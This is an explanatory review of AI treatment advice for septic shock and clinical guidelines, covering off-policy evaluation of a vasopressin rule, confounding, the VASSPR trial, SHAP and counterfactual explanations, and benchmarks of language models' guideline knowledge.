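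Starting vasopressin when the dose reaches 0.20 is early but hardly unusual. If the dose has risen from 0.12 to 0.20 in the past two hours, the advice to add vasopressin is "recommended", although it would depart from a hospital protocol with a threshold of 0.25.

If a patient's dose has been steady at 0.08, the same advice is classed as "not addressed" because the dose is not escalating. A quarter of the patients for whom the rule advised vasopressin had a norepinephrine dose of 0.08 or lower at that point.

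A guideline check can therefore show whether the drug is allowed for this patient, but not whether starting at 0.20 instead of 0.37 saves lives. The recommendation draws on nine trials with 1,439 patients, which together suggest about 11% fewer deaths when doctors add vasopressin than when they only increase norepinephrine (confidence interval: 21% fewer to 1% more). Those trials compared giving the drug with not giving it, and the panel lists the best time to start among the questions that need more research.

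Before 2026, some trial evidence suggested that starting vasopressin early might help. In VASST, patients with milder shock seemed to do better on vasopressin; 26.5% died within 28 days, compared with 35.7% of those not given it. But a test of whether the effect differed between milder and more severe shock was inconclusive. Medscape also describes a trial, published only as an abstract, of 387 patients on low doses of norepinephrine, in which 34.0% died with added vasopressin and 42.3% without.

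### Estimating the results of advice that nobody followed

OVISS recommended vasopressin for 8,884 of the external patients, while clinicians gave it to 3,186. At least 5,698 patients therefore never received the recommended treatment, so there is no record of how they would have fared with it. Off-policy evaluation methods try to estimate a policy's results from the records of patients whom doctors treated differently.

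OVISS used a version called weighted importance sampling. It gives most weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy advises, especially if doctors seldom do that. For patient *i*, the weight is

wᵢ = product over all hours of [π(action | state) ÷ b(action | state)]

Here π is the probability that the new policy would choose the action the patient actually received, and b is the probability that clinicians would choose it. If Gᵢ is the patient's total reward, the policy's estimated value is

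V = (w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + wₙGₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

In this example, three imaginary patients each have two hourly decisions. The new rule is always to wait in the first hour and start vasopressin in the second. In each hour, clinicians start it 20% of the time and wait 80%. For simplicity, G is 1 if the patient survives and 0 if the patient dies.

| Patient | What the doctor did | Weight | Outcome |
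|---|---|---|---|
| A | Waited, then started | (1 ÷ 0.8) × (1 ÷ 0.2) = 6.25 | Survived |
| B | Waited, then waited again | (1 ÷ 0.8) × (0 ÷ 0.8) = 0 | Survived |
| C | Started in the first hour | 0 ÷ 0.2 = 0 | Died |

Two of the three patients survived, so the clinicians' result is 67%. The estimate for the new rule is (6.25 × 1 + 0 + 0) ÷ 6.25, or 100%. This estimate depends only on patient A, and it would be 0% if that patient had died.

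Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, which is (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights) and equals 1 here. Larger datasets help less than one might expect, because the weights multiply from hour to hour. If clinicians agree with a rule in 90% of hours, they will agree with it for 24 hours straight in only about 8% of patients. Evaluators can avoid weights of exactly zero by softening the rule to give every action some probability, but a few patients may still dominate the result.

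The real data had the same difficulty. Clinicians started vasopressin at some point in 2,362 of the patients for whom the rule advised it. In 338 of these patients (14%), they started it in the same hour that the rule advised.

The learned rule scored 31 more reward points than clinicians by this method in the validation data, with an interval of 15 to 52. In the smaller set of 628 California patients the researchers had set aside, the difference was 15 points, with an interval of −48 to 129, which is consistent with either a large benefit or a large harm.

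The Bottom Line's review is mostly favourable to the study but raises several objections to the calculation. The method gives little weight to cases where the rule and the clinician disagree, which are probably the difficult cases where advice would be most useful. The value of b also has to come from a model of what clinicians do, and the study did not report how accurate that model was. An error in b makes the weights wrong. If clinicians take an action 1% of the time and the model estimates 2%, the weight for that hour is half what it should be.

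Another objection is that the training algorithm, fitted Q-iteration, could choose actions that doctors had never taken in a given state, without any penalty. It estimates Q for such an action by extrapolating from other patients. Newer methods lower the estimate when the records contain little to support it, which makes a policy less likely to depart from practice based on a guess.

### Confounding

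The odds ratio of 0.81 comes from a separate analysis, which has its own weakness of confounding. This occurs when something affects both the treatment a patient gets and the outcome, so that the treatment appears to cause a difference it did not.

Suppose two patients have the same norepinephrine dose, lactate and organ scores, and the rule recommends vasopressin for both. One has a chest infection that is responding to antibiotics. The team starts vasopressin straight away and he recovers. The other has an undiscovered abscess. The team spends three hours on scans, starts vasopressin late, and he dies. In the data, agreement with the rule is associated with survival, but the abscess explains the death at least as well as the late vasopressin does. OVISS had no data on the source of infection or how soon surgeons dealt with it.

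The bias can also work in the opposite direction. A doctor may withhold treatment that the rule recommends because the patient is visibly improving. Patients whose doctors disagree with the rule then survive more often, which makes the rule look worse than it is.

In *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, Rimawi (2025) reports that patients who got vasopressin at higher norepinephrine doses or lactate levels died more often. He attributes this to how sick they were when the drug was started rather than to its exact timing. Kalimouttou and colleagues add that their own results may have another explanation, since doctors who start vasopressin early may also be watching their patients more closely.

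The researchers adjusted for the differences they could measure by weighting each patient according to how likely the patient's treatment was, given the recorded data. They then ran three checks for differences they could not measure.

The first was an E-value, which expresses how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to account for the whole result. Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding's formula, for a risk ratio RR above 1, is

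E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

Inverting the odds ratio of 0.81 gives 1.23. Because many of the patients died, the square root, 1.11, approximates the risk ratio. The formula then gives 1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11) = 1.46, the figure in the study. To fully explain the association, a hidden variable would have to change both the likelihood of agreement with the rule and the risk of death by a factor of at least 1.46, beyond the effects of the measured variables. For the end of the confidence interval closest to no effect, 0.91, the same calculation gives only 1.27.

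Those thresholds are not high for intensive care. In-hospital mortality ranged from 28% to 43% across the three external datasets, a ratio of about 1.5. An undrained abscess could plausibly make as much difference.

The second check added information about the hospital and the intensive care unit. This gave an odds ratio of 0.87 in the Pittsburgh data, with an interval of 0.75 to 1.01. The researchers call this consistent with the main result. The estimate points in the same direction, but the interval now includes 1, which would mean no effect.

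The third check was a set of falsification tests, which look for an association where there should be none. One tested whether agreement with the rule predicted death in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered hour, and it showed no clear association (odds ratio 1.17, interval 0.94 to 1.44). This test can catch some statistical errors, but it is poor at detecting confounding. An undrained abscess raises the risk of death equally in odd- and even-numbered hours, so the test would show no association even if abscesses explained the entire benefit.

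The other falsification test replaced the learned rule with a crude one that starts vasopressin in every patient two hours after shock begins. Agreement with that rule had no clear association with death either (odds ratio 1.10, interval 0.94 to 1.30). The researchers treated this as a sign that their method does not find a benefit for every rule. The result is also a reason to doubt that starting early helps patients in general.

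The result was sensitive to other choices too. With γ at 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio moved to 0.91 and the interval included 1. With two-hour instead of one-hour blocks, the results were not statistically significant. An effect that depends on the length of a time block needs confirmation from a trial, though this sensitivity doesn't show that the rule is wrong. Kalimouttou and colleagues also say a trial should come before bedside use.

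In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in hospital mortality*, the intensive care doctor Natalie Achamallah said that OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning is better than clinicians at these decisions. She thought it did show that outcomes are better when vasopressin is started earlier, at much lower norepinephrine doses. She is right on the first point, but on the second she mistakes an association for an effect.

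### The trial of an earlier threshold

VASSPR, a trial published in October 2026, later tested the second claim by comparing two hospital strategies in 3,959 patients with septic shock. One was to recommend vasopressin once the dose of other vasopressors reached the equivalent of 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine, and the other was to recommend waiting until it reached 0.4.

Europa Press' *Administrar antes un medicamento para el choque séptico no mejora la supervivencia* reports that the trial took place at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. It randomised whole hospitals, which switched between strategies, according to University of Aberdeen's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Trial*. The threshold in force when a patient arrived therefore depended on chance, not on a doctor's impression of how sick the patient was.

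HealthDay's *Initiating Vasopressin at Lower Threshold Does Not Reduce Septic Shock Mortality* (2026) reports the results. Among patients whose treatment was likely to differ between the strategies, 68.0% received vasopressin under the lower threshold and 42.7% under the higher one. The median dose of other vasopressors before vasopressin was started was 0.14 under the lower threshold and 0.34 under the higher one. Within 28 days, 31.8% and 33.0% of patients died, respectively. Both groups had a median of 29 days without kidney replacement, though a median can hide a difference among the minority who need such treatment.

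The gap between 0.14 and 0.34 is close to the gap between the learned rule and clinicians in OVISS, 0.20 and 0.37. If starting at the lower dose explained the odds ratio of 0.81, VASSPR should have had a good chance of detecting a similar effect. The trial's death rates give an unadjusted odds ratio of about 0.95. The two ratios are not strictly comparable, because OVISS measured agreement hour by hour and many patients in the trial's higher-threshold group also got vasopressin. A small benefit remains possible, but the lead investigator, Ithan Peltan, concludes that hospitals can take the more conservative approach.

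The same split appears in earlier research. In the observational studies covered by the review *Early vasopressin administration in septic shock*, patients who got vasopressin early died less often and spent about a day less in intensive care. Observational studies can share a bias, so their agreement with OVISS adds less support than one might expect from the number of studies.

VASSPR did not test the learned rule. The rule combines the norepinephrine dose with time, lactate, organ failure and other data, and its developers could argue that the benefit comes from choosing the right patients, which a fixed threshold cannot do. That hypothesis is reasonable, but narrower than "start earlier". A clinician advised to start at 0.20 now has a trial that found no benefit from early starts in general, and only observational evidence that this patient is an exception.

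Two further trials concern when to start vasopressin. FindATrial's *Comparing early vasopressin to norepinephrine for treating septic shock* describes NoVa, a trial run from a Brazilian hospital that plans to enrol 2,800 adults and compare early vasopressin with norepinephrine followed by vasopressin if needed. FindATrial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock* describes a pilot at the Cleveland Clinic that plans to enrol 300. The pilot uses decision support in the hospital's record system to assign patients at random to an early or a standard start, based on their norepinephrine dose. Neither trial tests the OVISS rule, but the Cleveland design could be adapted to do so by randomising patients to the rule's advice or to usual care.

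## Explanations that show which patient data drove the advice

A learned treatment policy gives advice without reasons, so developers add an explanation afterwards. Often this is a bar chart of feature attributions, which show how much each of the patient's measurements raised or lowered the model's output.

### Shapley values

The best-known method is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) says many consider the "gold standard" for explaining individual predictions. It uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. In *Pre-AF 13* (2026), a study of heart rhythm risk, the players are the patient's measurements and the payout is the model's prediction. A measurement's share is the average difference it makes when it joins each possible combination of the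 others:

φᵢ = sum over all S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, S is any set of inputs that leaves out input i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the model's output when it is given only the inputs in S.

Suppose a model scores the case for starting vasopressin from 0 to 100 and recommends the drug when the score is above 50. Its two inputs are the patient's lactate, which is 4 mmol/L, and mean blood pressure, which is 60 mm Hg.

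| Inputs the model has | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 30 |
| Lactate only | 50 |
| Blood pressure only | 40 |
| Both | 80 |

With two inputs, each bracketed weight is ½. Lactate adds 20 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its share is ½ × 20 + ½ × 40 = 30. Blood pressure adds 10 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its share is 20. The shares add up to 50, the difference between this patient's score and the starting score of 30.

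A real model needs a number in every field, so "lactate only" means the software fills in the blood pressure with values from other patients and averages the results. The choice of those patients affects each measurement's share. *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies* (2026) compares each patient with an average healthy one, while other software uses the average patient in the dataset. If everyone in the comparison group had a lactate of 4, lactate's share would be zero, even though the model would be the same.

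In the example, lactate alone adds 20 points and blood pressure alone adds 10, but together they add 50, so 20 points come from their joint effect. Shapley's formula splits those 20 points equally between the two, and another method might split them differently. Models that simply add up the effects of their inputs have no joint effect to split, and *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies* notes that the various methods then give the same result.

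### What drove the OVISS rule

Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated SHAP values for the moments when their rule recommended starting vasopressin. The four most important inputs were the time since shock began, the SOFA organ failure score, the norepinephrine dose and lactate.

The ranking shows how much each input influenced the rule's recommendation, not why the drug would help. All of these inputs except the time since shock began also appear in the reward. The attribution would look the same whether the norepinephrine dose ranks high because patients on certain doses survive more often with vasopressin, or because vasopressin lowers the dose, which earns a point even if the patient dies.

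Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) defend such explanations in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, but say that they describe a model's behaviour and have a causal interpretation only if the model itself is causal. The VASSPR trial's finding that a lower dose threshold did not improve survival therefore doesn't contradict the OVISS attribution, because the trial measured what happened to patients, while the attribution describes the rule.

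### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation gives a change in the inputs that would have changed the output, such as "with a lactate of 2, the advice would change". The software finds this change by altering the patient's data and rerunning the model, usually looking for the smallest change that alters the output. In the imaginary example, a lactate of 2 might lower the score from 80 to 45.

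If the advice depends on a lactate of 4, a clinician can check when the laboratory measured it. OVISS carried the last value forward whenever a new one was missing, so the advice could be relying on a result from before the patient improved. A repeat test might show whether the value is still current. If a lactate of 3.9 would change the advice, the patient is close to the model's dividing line, and the model only slightly favors its recommendation. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* warns that SHAP explanations can be unstable for patients near that line.

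A counterfactual is also easy to verify, because anyone with access to the model can enter the changed value and see whether the advice changes. But there are usually several counterfactuals for the same patient. A mean blood pressure of 72 might change the advice too, and a display that mentions only lactate would hide this. The altered patient may also be unrealistic, since in shock lactate rarely halves while every other measurement stays the same.

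The wording of an explanation can also mislead. *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026) showed clinicians statements such as "Reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would decrease risk by 15%." This describes how the model's output changes when someone enters a lower cholesterol value, but a doctor could easily read it as the benefit of a statin.

*Aumann-SHAP* (2026) gives an example in which two methods disagree on the direction of an input's effect. It compares two patients in a heart disease dataset. The patient without disease has a cholesterol of 240, a maximum heart rate of 171 and an ST depression (a change on the heart tracing during exercise) of 0.9. The patient with disease has values of 258, 157 and 2.6. Part of the difference in the model's output comes from the three inputs acting together. The paper's method gives cholesterol a negative share of that part,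 while a simpler method gives it a positive share. The whole joint effect is only about 0.01, but the paper warns that getting the sign wrong could direct treatment at the wrong target. Even the correct sign would not show that lowering cholesterol helps.

### Comparing attributions with guideline criteria

Comparing an attribution with a guideline shows which of the guideline's criteria the model uses, which it ignores, and which of the model's inputs the guideline doesn't mention. Kalimouttou and colleagues summarise the 2021 sepsis guideline's trigger for vasopressin as a mean blood pressure that remains inadequate despite low to moderate doses of norepinephrine.

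| Input | Part of the 2021 trigger? | Among the rule's top four? |
|---|---|---|
| Norepinephrine dose | Yes | Yes |
| Mean blood pressure | Yes | No |
| Time since shock began | No | Yes |
| SOFA score | No | Yes |
| Lactate | No | Yes |

The last three rows show where a clinician should look for the source of a departure. The second row is harder to interpret. The rule may make little use of blood pressure. It may also get much the same information from the norepinephrine dose, which staff raise when the pressure is low. To find out, someone would have to change only the blood pressure and rerun the rule.

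Even the match in the first row is weaker than it looks, because the 2026 guideline refers to an *escalating* dose. A high share for "norepinephrine dose" does not show whether the rule responded to a rise in the dose or only to a high dose.

Researchers often report such matches as reassurance. For example, *Explainable Transfer Learning with Residual Attention BiLSTM* describes its top-ranked inputs for heart disease, including chest pain type and maximum heart rate, as consistent with European and American guidelines. But a list of matches can't show which criteria the model left out. *Explainability in action* more carefully treats agreement with the clinical literature as a "descriptive plausibility check" rather than as validation or causal evidence.

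Sonna and Grastien (2026), in *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning*, propose a stricter test that looks for the smallest sets of patient facts that guarantee the model's output whatever the other facts are. If a criterion should settle a diagnosis by itself but one of these sets omits it, the model can reach the right answer for some other reason, and the strict definition counts this as misaligned. A relaxed version requires only that at least one set contains the criterion, which is fairer when there is a second good reason for the diagnosis. They took their criteria from patterns in the training data, but a hospital could use a guideline's criteria instead.

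### A study that measured agreement

*Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2023) compared attributions with an Australian hospital's alert protocol. The models predicted which ward patients would set off a "red flag" alert in the next eight hours. A reading such as blood pressure, pulse or oxygen saturation triggers the alert, and the hospital's system records which one. For each correct prediction, the researchers checked whether the top-ranked input in the explanation was the measurement that later triggered the alert.

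In a tree-based model explained with SHAP, the input ranked most important was administrative, such as the length of stay, in 37% of correct predictions. In a neural network, the figure was 13% with SHAP and 2.7% with Deep Taylor Decomposition, which works back from the output through the network's neurons. Because administrative inputs could not match the protocol, agreement with it could be at most 63%, 87% and about 97%, respectively.

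A mismatch here isn't necessarily a fault in the model, because the prediction comes hours before the alert and a long stay may be a real warning sign, even though a nurse can't treat it. The models predicted alerts rather than recommending treatments, so the percentages may not carry over to a system like OVISS.

### When explanation methods disagree

The 13% and the 2.7% come from the same neural network, so the difference lies in the explanation methods. The two methods' results, averaged over all patients in the first training run, had the same top five inputs in a different order. For individual patients, Brankovic and colleagues compared all the methods across five training runs and found the same top input in 84% of cases, the same top two in 20% and the same top three in under 3%. Some of this disagreement may be genuine, because the comparison included different models, which can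 use different data. The 84% is also hard to reconcile with the figures on administrative inputs, which imply more disagreement, unless the two calculations cover different patients.

One cause is correlation between medical measurements. Systolic and mean blood pressure carry much the same information, so a model can rely on either, and an explanation method can credit either. *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed using EMR* (Brankovic, Huang and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that SHAP can give incorrect explanations when inputs are highly correlated.

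Another cause is that the methods measure different things. LIME, the main alternative to SHAP, makes slightly altered copies of the patient and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. Permutation importance shuffles one input among all the patients and records how much accuracy drops. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* compared the rankings from these two methods and SHAP, and the highest correlation between any two was 0.11, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Rankings can differ this much even when all three are calculated correctly, but a clinician who sees only one chart would not know that another method ranks the inputs differently.

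How much the methods agree also depends on the model they explain. In *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, SHAP and LIME shared between one and four of their top five inputs, depending on the model and the stage of disease. The average overlap across stages ranged from 2.5 inputs for logistic regression to 4 for a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees).

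In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about such disagreement. They showed the clinicians two patients from the same kind of alert system, each with explanations from two methods. For the first patient, one method's top factor was the vital sign that later triggered the alert, but the other method's three factors did not include it. For the second, both methods included the vital sign that triggered the alert but ranked it differently.

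The clinicians mostly didn't mind, as long as the alerts were accurate and the reasons made clinical sense. One senior doctor said he could think of many cases where different evidence led to the same conclusion. Another preferred one method because "it fits with my ground truth".

That is a sensible attitude to an alert, which only prompts someone to go and look at the patient. But the clinicians were judging plausibility. They compared the reasons with their own understanding of the patient, and couldn't tell from what they saw which factors had moved the model. Even an explanation that matches the triggering vital sign may not be faithful to the model, because the match only shows what happened to the patient. The model may have predicted the alert from the length of stay, in which case the explanation that looked worse was the faithful one. To compare the two explanation methods, a researcher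 would have to change the inputs that each ranks highest and see which change moves the output more.

Every prediction in the interviews was also correct, so Rahman and colleagues could not observe how clinicians respond to a convincing reason for a false alarm. Clinicians who tolerate odd reasons for a prediction may also not tolerate them for a treatment recommendation. One doctor trusted the system to list the patients he should see first, but not to tell him which drug or dose to use.

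### Validation or explanation

Because of problems like these, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that explanations can help describe how a model behaves in general but cannot justify trust in a single decision. The user has to judge whether the explanation makes sense for this patient, and tends to rely on intuition to do so. They argued that trust should instead come from thorough validation, which tests the model on patients it was not trained on. They did not want to abolish explanations, and *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report of a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using them to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases.

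Boris Babic and colleagues made a related objection in *Science* the same year. According to HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*, they said after-the-fact explanations produce "ersatz understanding", in which people wrongly believe they understand the model better.

Cinà and colleagues reply that every medical model should be thoroughly validated anyway, so developers don't have to choose between validation and explanation. They also think the objection about single patients applies mainly to images. When software highlights part of a scan, nobody knows whether the model recognised the kidney or something else in that area. But a glucose value in a health record has a clear meaning, so a doctor can judge whether it is a sensible reason for the recommendation. Explanations may also expose an implausible model before anyone spends money on a trial.

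The reply about images is only partly convincing. Clinicians know what a lactate of 4 means, but the explanation doesn't show how the model used that value. The disagreements between methods described above also all come from data with clearly labelled inputs.

The argument about implausible models is stronger. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a prostate cancer study, tested whether clinicians could use SHAP charts to tell apart pairs of models that performed about equally well but behaved differently. Performance figures could not have distinguished those models. They also might not show that a model recommends albumin because of the patient's ward, if its developers tested it in the same hospital.

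The type of validation also matters, since testing OVISS on external datasets could not remove confounding. Attributions cannot replace a missing trial, and they are more useful for finding reasons to reject advice, such as its reliance on an outdated lactate result or an irrelevant ward, than for justifying its acceptance.

Sokol and colleagues would change the task so that software follows the course of an illness. They describe two patients, one getting worse and one recovering, whose data are identical at one moment. A model given only the data from that moment makes the same prediction for both. Its attributions would also be identical, so they would not show that one patient may be ready to go home while the other needs intensive care.

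## How well language models know and follow guidelines

A language model's rationale, unlike a bar chart of attributions, often includes claims about guidelines, such as what a guideline recommends or why this patient is an exception. A model can make a deliberate exception only if it has the right recommendation, either from its training or from supplied text. Researchers have therefore tested how accurately models reproduce guideline recommendations and how often their advice matches them.

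### Recognising, naming and following a recommendation

The largest of these tests is CPGBench, which Tan and colleagues published in March 2026. They used GPT-4o to extract 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines issued between 2015 and August 2025 in nine countries and regions and by two international organisations. For each recommendation, another model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote a conversation in which a clinician applies it to a patient. Eight models released between April 2024 and August 2025 then did two tasks.

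In the detection task, the model reads the whole conversation and lists any clinical recommendations it contains, with the title of the guideline behind each. GPT-4o then judges the list against the original recommendation. Content detection is the share of recommendations that the model listed, and title grounding is the share for which it gave the right guideline title.

In the adherence task, the conversation stops just before the clinician applies the recommendation, and the model writes the next reply with no other instructions. The judge checks whether each reply contains the recommendation, and adherence is the share of replies that do.

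| Model | Content detected | Guideline named | Followed | Followed, safety-critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 29.7% | 63.2% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6% | 13.2% | 50.0% | 48.7% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 71.1% | 4.8% | 49.3% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.8% | 8.0% | 45.9% | 44.3% |
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 7.9% | 41.8% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.0% | 4.2% | 37.3% | 32.9% |
| Huatuo-o1-7B | 77.3% | 3.6% | 29.5% | 25.1% |
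| Llama 3 8B | 79.4% | 5.3% | 21.8% | 16.7% |

The last column covers 6,632 recommendations where an omission, delay or mistake could lead to death or severe harm within hours to days. Every model detected these more often than those in the full set, but followed them less often.

Tan and colleagues call the difference between detection and adherence a "know-do" gap. The term probably overstates what the models know, because a model can pick out the recommendation by reading the conversation, without already knowing it. The model does have to recall the title, which is not in the conversation.

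Even GPT-5 named the right guideline for fewer than a third of the recommendations. These low title scores matter most to someone checking a rationale, because a clinician looking up the recommendation behind a departure may start with the wrong document.

The adherence score is harder to interpret. A score of 0 does not show that the model departed from the guideline, since a reply that first asks for a missing test result would probably score 0 too. The judge also could not give half marks to replies that were partly right. Human raters who checked a sample of its adherence scores gave half marks to about 44% of the replies, and the judge had scored 57% of those replies 0.

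A score of 1 does not show that the model used the guideline either. GPT-4o's answers matched some recommendations published after its release. Tan and colleagues looked at 20 such cases and found that some of the advice had appeared in earlier editions or papers, and some needed little more than ordinary tact. In one case, the guideline recommended the drug tebentafusp for a cancer of the eye, and the judge was lenient and accepted a general mention of immunotherapy.

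Fifty-six clinicians rated 1,500 of the conversations and found nearly all of them at least partly suitable for the two tasks. They gave more than half only partial marks for clinical soundness, for example because the simulated clinician had left out a treatment's risks. Clinicians and medical postgraduates also compared the judge's scores with their own. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.84 for content, 0.62 for titles and 0.70 for adherence. But these figures exclude the replies that humans gave half marks, where the judge's decision was most debatable.

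CPGBench also has no scores for doctors, so GPT-5's 63% does not show that it follows guidelines less often than they do. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, a Kenyan study, clinicians' answers averaged 2.86 out of 5 for alignment with guidelines, while the language models' answers averaged between 4.25 and 4.72.

The CPGBench scores are also dated. GPT-5 came out about 15 months after GPT-4o and did much better at both naming and following guidelines, so the leading models of late 2026 may well do better again. Published tests lag behind model releases. In a study published in October 2026, Lu and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to help write their rules, but tested models from 2024 and 2025.

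### A wrong answer with a good rationale

*MedGUIDE* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice questions with one correct answer, whereas several replies may be acceptable in a conversation. The questions were based on 55 decision trees for 17 cancers from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an American guideline body. Each path through a tree describes a type of patient and ends in a recommended next step. Language models wrote a case for each path, and the answer options were all the endpoints of that path's tree.

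Li and colleagues tested 25 models on 7,747 questions in 2025. GPT-4.1 did best, answering 64.4% correctly. Models with extra medical training generally did badly, and Meditron-70B got 25.3%. Li and colleagues suggest this is because most of them were built on older models that are worse at reasoning and following instructions.

These scores are a rough guide, because the questions had little expert review. The "six medical experts" who rated a sample of 500 questions were a third-year medical student and five people from biology, bioengineering and public health. A model trained on their ratings rated the rest. One question printed in the paper includes its own answer, stating that the plan is six cycles of arsenic trioxide as consolidation therapy and then asking what the consolidation therapy should be.

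In one of the paper's examples, a 16-year-old had Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, which had spread to his lungs. After treatment, the lung tumours were no longer visible on the scan. Under the NCCN tree, the next step was to consider radiation to both lungs. GPT-4.1 instead chose to continue chemotherapy, with surgery only to relieve symptoms. Its stated reasons were that chemotherapy would control microscopic disease throughout the body, while radiation could scar the lungs and damage the heart.

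This rationale reads like a justified departure because it weighs real harms against the benefits, but it never mentions what the guideline recommends. When the researchers put the decision tree in the prompt, GPT-4.1 chose radiation and traced the path that led there. The first answer was probably due to ignorance of the guideline, but a clinician who saw only the rationale could not have known this.

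### Supplying the guideline text

In MedGUIDE, putting the correct guideline decision tree in the prompt raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 64% to 77% and Meditron-70B's from 25% to 49%. A small classifier chose the correct tree in 98% of cases, so finding the guideline was not the main difficulty. Training models on the trees without including the tree in the prompt helped most of them very little.

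Even when given the right tree, the best model got more than a fifth of the questions wrong. Some of those questions may be faulty, but the other errors can't be due to a missing guideline. Lu and colleagues found something similar on MEGA-CDP, a benchmark that asks for both a decision path and a conclusion. With the guideline supplied, Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, reached the reference conclusion in 83.2% of cases. When the model only extracted the patient's facts, and fixed rules then applied the guideline, the figure was 96.3%. Most of the model's errors were therefore in applying the guideline, not in reading the case.

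Hospitals have too many guidelines to put them all in every prompt, so most systems use retrieval. The software searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. This can be much less accurate than supplying the right guideline directly. When Lu and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on MedGUIDE, it scored 68.8% with the guideline supplied directly and 51.7% with retrieval. Li and colleagues had measured 49.4% for the same model with no guideline at all. The comparison is loose because the two studies' set-ups differ, but it suggests that this form of retrieval barely improved the score. One possible reason is that a search returns separate passages from a decision tree whose branches make sense only together.

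Other retrieval systems have done better. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025) compared AMIE, Google's conversational medical system, with primary care doctors over three visits per patient. AMIE chose appropriate guidelines more often at the first visit, and its decisions matched guidelines more closely at all three. The comparison does not isolate the effect of retrieval, because AMIE differs from a doctor in many other ways. A clinic can replace AMIE's British guidelines with those of the World Health Organization. Advice that follows one set might depart from the other, so the rationale should name the guideline the system used.

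HemaGuide, an AI agent for blood cancers, provides a more direct test. Its developers compared its advice with the decisions of a tumour board, a meeting of specialists who agree on a patient's treatment. In *Clinical decision support in hematological malignancies using a case-grounded AI agent*, Zoller, Kalz and colleagues (2026) tested different combinations of its components and had two haematologists score the advice on 15 cases. A recommendation counted as correct if its average score for agreement with the board was at least 8 out of 10.

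| Type of case (5 of each) | What the model needed | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline covers it | Guideline flowcharts | 5 of 5 |
| Complex, often after earlier treatments | Similar past cases, research papers and added context | 4 of 5 |
| Depends on genetic findings | Tools for interpreting mutations | 5 of 5 |

The language model alone got none of the 15 right, though its average score was 4.1, so some of its advice had value. The sample was very small, with only five cases of each type. Still, the results make sense, because a flowchart is enough when the guideline gives an answer, and cases it doesn't answer need another source.

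For complex cases, that source includes more than 2,000 tumour board discussions from 2024 and 2025. HemaGuide can use these precedents to support its advice where a guideline offers little help, and it alerts the user when it finds no sufficiently similar case. But a precedent records what specialists decided, not whether the patient benefited. The system can copy a board's questionable habits and still score well for agreement with that board.

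Zoller and colleagues partly addressed this worry by testing HemaGuide on 555 cases from a second hospital, where it agreed with the tumor board in 81.8% of them. They also ran a one-month trial on 64 consecutive patients, without letting its advice affect care, and agreement was 82.8%. The models in these tests date from 2025. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *LLM Agent Shows Concordance With Tumor Board Decisions in Hematologic Malignancies* (2026), the investigators say they still need to show that the system improves patients' outcomes.

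### Real patient records

Benchmark cases usually contain little beyond the important facts, whereas in a hospital record those facts may be scattered across several long letters and scan reports.

*Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Practice Guideline–Concordant Treatment* (Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the records of 80 patients with severe aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. A team of heart specialists in Berlin had chosen open surgery for 24 of them and a new valve delivered by catheter for the other 56. The researchers gave the models either the original reports or a short summary that doctors had written, with or without a summary of the European guideline. They ran each prompt ten times.

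When the models had only the original reports, their agreement with the heart team (kappa) ranged from −0.47 to 0.22, so even the best did only slightly better than chance. When they had both the case summary and the guideline summary, kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.63. Much of the improvement therefore depended on doctors reading the documents first. The newest models in the study were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Current models handle long documents better, so the exact figures may not hold for them.

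In one of the paper's examples, Google's PaLM 2 made an error that retrieval cannot fix. The heart team had chosen surgery for a 56-year-old man with high blood pressure and a very low surgical risk. PaLM 2, which had the guideline summary, recommended the catheter procedure. It correctly stated that this is the preferred option for patients at high surgical risk, but falsely claimed that he was severely frail and had already had heart surgery. Because the false claims were about the patient, a check against the guideline alone would miss them.

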